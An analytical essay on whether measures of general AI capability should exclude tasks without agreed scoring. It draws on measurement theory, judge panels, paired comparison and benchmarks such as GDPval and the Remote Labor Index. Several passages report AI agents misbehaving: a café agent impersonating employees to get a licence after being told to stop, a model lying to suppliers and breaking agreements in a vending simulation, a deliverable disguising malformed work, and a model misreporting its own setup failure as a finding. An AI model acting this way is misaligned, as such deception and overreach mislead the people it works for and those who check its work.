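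Carl Hempel objected that a separate concept for every method would break science into fragments. Each benchmark would define its own general intelligence, and correcting an answer key would create another. Einstein objected that a physical theory can be good even if nobody can test each of its statements separately. Bridgman accepted something close to this. One of his own examples was the stress inside a solid body, which physicists know about only indirectly. Similarly, evaluators might have good indirect evidence of skill at choosing a research direction without an agreed score for any single choice.

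The best reply is to drop the claim about meaning and keep the advice about method. On the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, the later operationists in psychology used operational definitions as provisional tools for specifying which evidence they were relying on. Operationalism also remains a useful warning against extending a concept to a new domain without a way to measure it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, whose kilns were too hot for a mercury thermometer. Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with both scales, and got 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to some of Wedgwood's results because people who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver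 melts soon after it glows bright red, and Wedgwood's figures put its melting point far above that.

Wedgwood's scale had a repeatable procedure but still gave absurd temperatures. Daniell could criticise it without a better thermometer because he already knew a lot about heat. Similarly, when a benchmark score implies that a system can run a business or edit a novel, people who have done that work may not have an alternative test, but their knowledge is still evidence about whether the score is misleading.

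*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) offers a more ambitious modern defence of Boring. Many psychologists treat general intelligence as a hidden cause that makes people good or bad at many tests at once. The paper considers an alternative, in which abilities such as memory and language help each other to develop and no single cause lies behind them. A general score would then be an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. Its contents would define it, so intelligence really would be whatever the tests measure. But choosing what to include would be a practical matter, depending mainly on how well the index predicts things people care about, such as success at work. This doesn't favour exclusion in particular, because judged tasks would belong in the index if they improved its predictions.

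So premise 1 is too strong. A measure needs enough agreement for its scores to be informative, and how much is enough depends on the measure's other strengths.

### How much error judged tasks add

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since a task lacks agreed scoring when competent judges persistently disagree about it or when the result arrives too late. But the judges disagree about single pieces of work, and a measure of capability rates a system on many pieces. Two film critics may disagree about most of the year's releases and still agree that one studio makes better films than another. Disagreement over each item makes the total less reliable but not necessarily useless, and adding judges can make it more reliable again.

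In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for how much low reliability reduces the correlation between a test and a criterion, which is the outcome the test is supposed to predict. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that the test does not help to predict the outcome.

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

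The true correlation is the one an evaluator would find if neither score contained measurement error. Reliabilities lie between 0 and 1, so error pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect psychologists call attenuation.

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how well AI systems will do in a year of mixed paid work, and can measure that year's performance perfectly, so the criterion's reliability is 1. The evaluator has two tests. One contains only tasks with agreed scoring. The other is broader and includes tasks scored by judgment, which makes it less reliable but more like the paid work. The numbers in this example are invented.

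| Test | Reliability | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable tasks only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 × √0.95 = 0.58 |
| Scorable and judged tasks | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 × √0.70 = 0.75 |

The broad test predicts performance better, even though nearly a third of the variation in its scores is measurement error. It accounts for about 57% of the variation in performance, compared with 34% for the scorable test (these figures are the squared correlations). A less reliable measure of performance would shrink both correlations in the same proportion, so the broad test would still predict better.

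The result reverses in any of three circumstances, if the other numbers stay the same:

- The broad test's reliability falls below about 0.42. Judges who differed that much would cancel out the advantage of asking them.
- The broad test's true correlation falls below about 0.70, which could happen if the judged tasks were a poor imitation of real work.
- The scorable test's true correlation rises above about 0.77. This is where premise 4 comes in, because scorable tasks would predict that well if ability at judged work rose and fell with ability at scorable work.

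The formula therefore undermines the strict form of premise 1, since observers would agree less about the more useful test. It also shows that the error judged tasks add is not enough to decide whether to exclude them. That decision also requires estimates of the true correlations, and I know of no reason to expect those to favour one side in general.

The broad test is harder to defend when judging a single system. Random errors partly cancel in predictions across many systems, but a claim to have built AGI concerns one system and one pass mark. If scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in one system's score is about 2.2 points on the scorable test and 5.5 on the broad one. A system that deserved a score just below the pass mark would often pass the broad test by luck. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid disputes over a pass mark therefore has a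 reason to prefer the scorable test, though its score would be less closely related to the work.

Examination boards have had to make this choice for decades, because many exams contain both multiple-choice questions and essays. *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) examines how to weight the two. Suppose a multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90, an essay section has a reliability of 0.50, and both measure exactly the same ability. If the board gives them equal weight, the total has a reliability of about 0.82, which is lower than that of the multiple-choice section alone. Reliability is highest, at 0.91, when the essays get about 15% of the weight of the multiple-choice section, but the board would have to pay people to read thousands of essays to gain that 0.01.

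Real exams sometimes come close to this. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) analysed the American Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and United States history, which secondary-school students take for university credit. The written answers added little information to the multiple-choice scores. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that the multiple-choice and free-response sections of the computer science and chemistry exams mostly measured the same proficiency.

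This is probably the best precedent for exclusion, but it has limits. Markers of these exams share a guide, so the written answers also have agreed scoring, though to a lesser degree. The test-takers were students who had taken similar courses, whereas AI systems may have a very different pattern of strengths. Even for students, the evidence on what the two formats measure is still equivocal, according to *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016), which studied ten Advanced Placement exams.

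### Answer keys contain errors too

The comparison so far has assumed that the answer keys for scorable tasks are correct, which favors those tasks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and tested AI agents on them. They took unusual care over scoring. Because physicists can write the same formula in many ways, the team had the agents calculate numbers from their formulas, which a program could compare with the key.

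GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made mistakes on several problems that it had solved correctly. When the team consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions did not specify which conventions to use, so the team changed the answer key to accept the agents' different choices.

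Humanity's Last Exam had more serious trouble, although its rules required unambiguous answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published studies. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers put the figure at 18% after their own check. When the exam was built, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The makers also removed questions that leading models could answer, which makes errors in the key more common. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so the question stays in the exam.

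For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the help of subject experts and AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not count towards a model's score. Even so, the seven models in their main results table scored between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and about 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer.

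The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models on the full exam unchanged. The faulty key was therefore still a fair guide to the models' ranking, though a bad one to how capable each model was. This matters for any definition of AGI that sets a pass mark, because passing depends on the score itself. A system could have missed a 45% pass mark on the original exam and met it on the corrected one without any change in its ability.

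Defenders of exclusion can reply that people were able to find these errors because the answers can be checked. A physicist who rechecks a calculation can locate the mistake, and other physicists will then agree that it was one. Scale AI, which helped to make Humanity's Last Exam, has offered outsiders rewards for reporting major errors in it. A similar scheme is hard to imagine for a literary prize, because there is no agreed way to show that the judges made an error.

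The audit gives this reply some support. Among the questions they did not accept at once, Zhai and colleagues found that about 37% of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong, while they could not decide about most of the answers in the humanities and social sciences. But they could not decide about most of the physics and engineering answers either, and they had chosen to put questions from hard-to-verify fields in the uncertain group. Their results may reflect the reviewers' expertise and time as much as the subjects. Public checking makes errors correctable in principle, but correcting them still takes a lot of work.

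### Who gets to declare success

Premise 3 also warns that people with money at stake could use judged tasks to get the verdict they want, which is more worrying than random error. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that this already happens with AGI as a whole. They say that definitions of the term vary in ways that "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They think this vagueness has public consequences, and that promises of AGI helped to motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed and the Senate later removed.

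Companies may inflate their own scores, and judged tasks make this serious worry worse. A company that runs its own panel can choose the judges, write the marking guide and select which samples they see. It can also convene several panels and publish only the most favourable result. Outsiders would have trouble exposing any of this. People expect judges to differ on such tasks, so a different verdict from a second panel would prove very little, and the company could dismiss it as a matter of taste. A faulty proof is harder to defend because anyone can run the proof checker and show which line fails.

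A company can also benefit when an AI system is judged to have failed. When Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft had a reason to want the answer to be no. Without agreed scoring, each company could have hired distinguished judges who sincerely supported its side.

Excluding judged tasks would take away these opportunities, but a company could still choose which scorable benchmarks to report and what software surrounds the model during the test. A well-defined measure can also serve the interests of the companies that choose it. Hanna and Bender describe the $100 billion profit criterion as much better defined than the alternatives, yet it served the two companies' commercial interests more openly than any of the vague definitions did.

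Public checks can help even when an interested party does the marking. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and two of the eight models they tested were Qwen. The main results table includes one of the two, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the table's average of about 9. The team published its corrections, so a rival who suspects favouritism can check each one.

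Judged work can also be protected from cheating to some extent. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure-skating judge said she had been pressed to vote for the Russian pair. She later withdrew this account, but officials awarded a second gold medal to the Canadians. The sport's governing body later replaced its scoring system but kept the judges. Awarding medals for jump height would have made cheating much harder, but the medals would have gone to the best jumpers, who are not necessarily the best skaters overall.

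A test can also rely on judgement without being vague. For example, it could require a novel to win a majority of votes from a named jury that the AI company did not choose and that does not know who wrote the entries. That requirement is fairly precise, although the jurors may disagree about every book. To stop companies from declaring AGI whenever it suits them, people with no stake in the result should fix the tasks, the markers and the pass mark in advance. Brockman's and Huang's announcements in September 2026 would have failed that requirement whether or not it allowed judged tasks.

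## How tasks without agreed scoring can be measured

Premise 2 of the case for exclusion is that judged tasks don't let independent observers reach the same verdict. As with the two film critics, this premise is weaker for totals than for single verdicts. How much weaker depends on how the evaluator collects and combines the verdicts.

### Panels of judges

The simplest method is to ask several competent people to mark the same work without conferring, and then check how far they agree. The obvious measure, the percentage of matching verdicts, can be very misleading.

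In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects included an animated advertisement and a floor plan. Trained evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. But they accepted the best agent's work on only 2.5% of the projects, and when evaluators reject nearly everything, they would often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942).

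Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa was about 0.04 if individual evaluators passed 3% of the deliverables, and about 0.41 if they passed 5%. The 94.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence that the evaluators could recognise acceptable work, because they saw so little of it. Other checks are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the evaluators had passed. Two of these researchers also re-examined deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

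The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing the first, the second or neither. They agreed only 56.9% of the time, but they would have agreed 33% of the time by chance, so kappa was about 0.36. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, which is better evidence than the agreement rate that they were responding to something in the work.

Kappa as defined here describes a pair of judges, whereas a score usually comes from a whole panel. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliability grows with the number of judges:

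reliability of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge, which an evaluator can estimate from the correlation between two judges' marks. If r is 0.40, which would be poor for an exam, four judges together have a reliability of 1.6/2.2, or 0.73, and nine have 3.6/4.2, or 0.86. Doubling the panel to 18 adds only about 0.07.

The formula works because averaging keeps whatever the judges' marks have in common, while their individual errors, such as those caused by a bad mood or a dislike of the font, partly cancel out. The judges must not confer, because a persuasive judge could pass their own error on to the others.

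Averaging also preserves any bias that all the judges share. Suppose that 40% of the variation in one judge's marks is common to all the judges and 60% is private error. If the common part is all quality, a panel of nine measures quality with a reliability of 0.86. Now suppose that the common part is 25% quality and 15% a preference for attractive formatting. The formula still gives 0.86, because the judges agree just as much as before, but quality accounts for only 54% of the variation in their average mark. Adding more judges could never raise that share above 62.5%.

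The main precedent for using panels on work with no answer key comes from research on creativity. In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. She tested this on children's collages, among other things. Her judges knew the field, worked alone and saw the products in random order. They rated the products relative to one another rather than to an ideal, and used their own idea of creativity instead of a marking guide. They also rated other qualities, such as technical skill, so that Amabile could check whether they were simply calling neat work creative. Some tests of emotional intelligence go further and mark an answer as correct because most people give it.

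Panels that follow her method can produce reliable scores for tasks without agreed scoring. They commonly reach reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, even when individual judges don't agree closely. If ten judges together have a reliability of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that each has a reliability of only about 0.29. Two of them would often disagree about a particular collage, but a second panel of ten would rank the whole set in much the same way.

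However, the choice of judges affects the ratings. In 2008, James Kaufman and colleagues had ten experts and 106 non-experts rate 205 poems, and the two groups' ratings were quite different. Reliability also depends on how much the works vary in quality, because it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. Judges who easily rank collages by a mixed group of children would have much more trouble with a set of prizewinning ones. Evaluators comparing the leading AI models, which are often close in quality, will probably need larger panels.

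Large panels of human evaluators are expensive but possible. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 text-based work tasks, roughly ten per task.

### Paired comparison

Two judges who disagree on whether a report deserves six or eight out of ten may still agree that it is better than another report. In paired comparison, a judge sees two unlabelled pieces of work and says which is better, so it doesn't matter if some judges mark more strictly than others.

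Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning such preferences into a scale in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, s, and the model assumes that

probability that judges prefer A to B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, judges should prefer A 75% of the time. If B is three times as strong as C, they should prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two directly. A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. AI leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

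The model rates everything on a single scale, which fits real preferences only roughly. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professionals' rating at 1,000, and the best agent, Manus, scored 509. At that gap, Manus should win about 6% of its comparisons with professionals, but evaluators accepted its work on 2.5% of projects.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to use paired comparison on professional work. It covers 44 occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, a finished product and often some reference files. The retail tasks, for example, included revenue forecasts and executive presentations. A task took a professional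 seven hours on average, and a few took weeks.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled products. Each comparison usually took over an hour. Each AI model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human's work, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

In GDPval, two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders who chose at random would score at least 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is at most about 0.42. That figure is only a rough guide, because Patwardhan and colleagues think the usual chance-corrected statistics suit their ordered grades less well. With this much disagreement, many GDPval tasks probably lack agreed scoring.

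The totals are still informative. Graders rated GPT-4o's work better than the professional's 12.5% of the time and GPT-5's 39.0% of the time, a gap far too large to come from random disagreement. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Even if all nine comparisons on each task had the same result, the margin of error for a sample of 220 tasks would be about seven percentage points. An evaluator could use the 47.6% figure, but not to determine whether Claude had reached 50%.

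Some of GDPval's weaknesses come from the method. Graders could sometimes guess which model produced a file, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If professionals as a group resent or admire AI work, averaging their grades won't remove that bias. A single win rate also combines different qualities. Claude did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a client who cares only about correct figures would rank the two differently from one who needs attractive slides.

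A win rate also doesn't show how badly a model lost. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 products that graders had rejected. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures like a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the expert judged GPT-5's work to be better. The win rate counts a catastrophic failure and a slightly weaker product as one loss each, although a hospital would want to know about the catastrophic failures first.

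Other weaknesses come from the choice of tasks. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one request. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs.

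### Rubrics and AI graders

Paying a professional to spend an hour on each comparison is expensive, so evaluators look for ways to use less expert time. One way is to write a rubric, which lists specific things that good work must do. Markers who disagree about whether a memo is good can usually agree on whether it states the deadline.

A rubric may leave out what makes the work good. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, where the important qualities are hard to specify. Similarly, reviewers can reject a program that passes all its tests.

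Rubric scores are also easy to misread. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. One such mistake can ruin an experiment, however many other rubric items the work meets. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met the employee standard.

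AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has the same gap between partial and complete success. It gives models up to a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files to sort through. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said that Claude Fable 5 led the field but did everything a task required only about 3% of the time. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave the newer model a rubric score of 66.1% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Both the model and the benchmark version had changed, but rubric scores and complete-success rates can differ this much even for a single model. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent rubric items, it will meet all 20 in only 12% of tasks.

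Anthropic's page also lists Elo ratings for AA-Briefcase, which rank the models differently from the rubric scores. Fable 5.2 has the highest rubric score, but Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest Elo rating, though only by 1800 to Fable's 1785. Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have similar rubric scores, 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus about three times out of four. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the judges noticed some merit that the rubric omits or rewarded something irrelevant, such as polish.

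The other way to save expert time is to have an AI model mark the work. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader for GDPval based on GPT-5, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random grading would give 50%, so the grader's agreement was 16 points above chance and the humans' was 21, a difference of about a quarter. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Human graders also agreed less about the stronger models, so self-preference is probably only part of the explanation.

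In 2025 OpenAI recommended human graders for GDPval and offered an AI grader as a cheaper, experimental substitute. The later GDPval results that Wiblin discusses all come from AI graders. By July 2026 these graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Wiblin suspects that human graders would be less generous to the model. But AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier, so he is confident that the models have improved a great deal.

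The Remote Labor Index allows a direct check of how lenient an AI grader can be. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened both deliverables in real software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the 3.3% from human evaluators, then tried it on two newer models.

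| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge passed two to three times as much work as the human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). The faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam also preserved the ranking, but they lowered the scores. An AI grader may therefore be good enough to show which of two models is better, but useless for judging whether either one meets a pass mark.

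AI graders are unreliable partly because checking the work takes skills that the models lack. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the trick, but an AI grader that can't reliably operate the software won't catch it. Calibrating the grader on older models' work doesn't help with faults that only newer models are skilled enough to hide, so evaluators who use one should keep paying people to mark a sample of each new model's work.

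Graders can also favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured this on a benchmark where an AI grader compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The model that had written the reference answers was tested with only the requested wordiness changed, and its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be brief and 64.3% when asked to be wordy. The paper then estimated statistically what the grader would have preferred if the answers had been equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Such a correction works only for biases that have already been identified and can be measured. It may also remove a real advantage, since some long answers are better because they contain more.

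### Real outcomes

For some tasks, an evaluator can observe the outcome instead of relying on judges. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The agents hire staff, order stock and deal with the authorities. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries in two months, while its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

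Even a bank balance depends on what the evaluator counts. The shop that had lost $62,000 after four months was presumably the same one. It was behind on its rent, so its bank balance was probably higher than its results justified.

Profit is an exact but very noisy measure of ability, and one café or shop is too small a sample to separate skill from luck. Andon Labs has also run more trials on a smaller scale. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. But seven is still a small sample, and the customers were hardly typical.

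The balance also leaves out how the café's agent behaved. The agent invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and tried again under another employee's name after being told to stop. If the impersonation had worked, the café might have made more money.

Simulation makes trials cheap. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers, fees and disruptions. Wiblin reports that models typically ended with about $10,000 by July 2026, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn over $60,000. The headline score is the average of five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. If a model's final balance varied between runs with a standard deviation of $4,000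 (an invented figure), the five-run average would have a typical error of about $1,800. A $2,000 gap between two models could then easily be luck. Twenty runs would halve the error, and they would be affordable in a simulation, whereas running twenty real cafés would not.

The other problem is that profit can reward dishonesty, which more runs would not fix. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version with competing machines in which three models could email one another, and reports that Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it won by lying to suppliers and breaking 11 agreements with its competitors. Wiblin adds that some recent models have earned less in Vending-Bench 2 because their developers trained them to behave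 more ethically. Treating the final balance as a measure of business ability would mean concluding that honesty made those models less capable.

The Remote Labor Index uses real commissions and has judges stand in for the client. Its projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

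The rise since 2025 comes partly from changes in how the agents were run. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise its work, whereas the computer-use agents in the first round had a default limit of one hour. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the AI work improved and its faults became harder to spot. But agreement is stronger evidence of reliable scoring at the new pass rate, because two people who each passed 41% of projects at random would agree only 52% of the time. If evaluators still agreed on 94% of verdicts, their kappa would be almost 0.9.

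For practical reasons, even the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that requires a team or conversations with the client. The paper warns that an AI system could score 100% and still do worse than people on the kinds of work left out.

### When judges want different things

More judges, better rubrics and longer trials help when people are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes get it wrong, but not when they want different things. Suppose twenty advisers score an AI system's advice to the woman who is deciding whether to give up her job to care for her father. If all twenty give it five out of ten, the advice is mediocre. If ten who put family duty first give it nine and ten who put her freedom first give it one, the average is also five, but none of them thinks the advice is mediocre.

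A paired comparison has the same problem, because it rates two answers as equally good when half the judges strongly prefer one and half the other. Majority voting has it too. When evaluators compare two AI deliverables and one prefers the first, another prefers the second and a third sees no difference, the Remote Labor Index records indifference, just as it would if all three had seen no difference.

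An evaluator can find out whether disagreement between judges is noise or a stable difference by asking the same judges to mark the same work again some weeks later. If each judge's marks change a lot, the disagreement is mostly noise, and a larger panel will reduce it. If each judge gives nearly the same marks as before and the judges still differ from one another, the difference is stable. It may come from values, taste, or a belief that one judge holds and the others don't. Discussion may remove a difference in belief, but it is less likely to remove a difference in values, such as a disagreement about what a daughter owes her father.

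When the difference is stable, the evaluator should report how the verdicts were distributed, since a distribution can be a good measurement. If 60% of 400 randomly chosen editors would publish a story, a second random sample of 400 will usually come within about seven points of that figure, even though the editors disagree about the story. Independent observers can then confirm the split, which is the kind of public check that supporters of exclusion want.

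The evaluator still has to decide whom to ask. A panel of nurses and a panel of employment lawyers might each show a stable split over the advice to the daughter, one mostly in favour and the other mostly against. A published profile can show both results, but a pass mark needs a rule for combining them, such as requiring a majority on each panel. People who disagree about the advice may well disagree about the rule too.

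## Construct definition: what exclusion leaves out

Panels, paired comparisons and repeated trials can make judged work measurable, but they take more resources than an answer key. Whether they are worth it depends on what the final score is supposed to describe. If general capability includes choosing a research direction, a test that includes no such task has a gap, and consistent scores on everything else won't reveal it. Psychologists have long had to look for such gaps because they test attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

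### How a construct gets its meaning

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what evidence a test needed before publication. An employer who uses a block-moving test to predict job performance can compare the scores with people's later work. Anxiety tests are harder to check, because there is no single outcome that everyone accepts as the true measure of anxiety. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws connect the construct with other constructs or with things people can observe. They may be rough and statistical, but some of them must lead to predictions that could fail.

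Their example was a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. By itself, this correlation shows only that the scores are related to sweating. Once someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and more evidence becomes relevant. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition would explain this pattern poorly. None of these results defines anxiety, and a psychologist could replace any of them, but together they make the anxiety interpretation credible.

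General capability also has a network of predictions, though a sketchy one. People who consider a system generally capable usually expect it to pick up an unfamiliar job quickly, cope with vague instructions, give sensible advice and notice when a plan isn't working. Several of these predictions concern judged work. An evaluator who drops judged tasks from the measure can still use them to check it, for example by seeing whether systems with high scores also produce work that professionals prefer. Excluding judged tasks from the definition as well would rule out that check.

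Cronbach and Meehl also describe a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Scores on four of the parts correlate, and the psychologist decides that intelligence is skill at manipulating words. Then scores on a test with patterned blocks, for which the examiner mimes the instructions, turn out to correlate with the same four. The verbal interpretation fails, and only a different kind of task could have revealed this. An evaluator who uses only tasks with answer keys is in the same position as the psychologist before the block test. The scores may correlate because of general capability or because all the tasks reward some narrower skill, and adding more tasks of the same kind can't show which.

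The same paper contains a more encouraging precedent for exclusion. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955 they trusted the scale more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for something that was holding him back or misleading the teachers. So people can come to trust a scorable test more than the judgements that first supported it. But Binet's scale had to agree with those judgements first, and psychologists discarded earlier measures, such as reaction time, that did not. To earn the same trust, a scorable test of AI must first be compared with some work that people have judged.

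### Too narrow or too broad

Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two main ways in which a test can misrepresent a construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct consistently affects the scores. A history exam full of long sentences, for example, gives low marks to students who know the history but read slowly. Scores can also be too high, as when a student has already practised the passage used in the exam.

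Scores on judged tasks are prone to what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, such as the effect of graders' preference for attractive formatting. Excluding these tasks removes such effects, along with graders' random disagreements, which are a problem of reliability rather than construct-irrelevant variance. But it also removes most of management, design and advice from the test, and so increases construct underrepresentation.

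Excluding tasks without agreed scoring removes only some of the irrelevant influences on scores, because scorable tasks have their own. Even when marking is consistent, a model may solve a problem and lose the mark because it put the answer in the wrong format, or get the mark because the question was in its training data.

People also disagree about which influences are irrelevant. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, a slide's appearance should not affect a score for accounting knowledge, but a consultant whose slides confuse the client has done the job badly. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the construct includes before dismissing part of a judge's verdict as contamination, and can't use the contamination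 to justify that decision.

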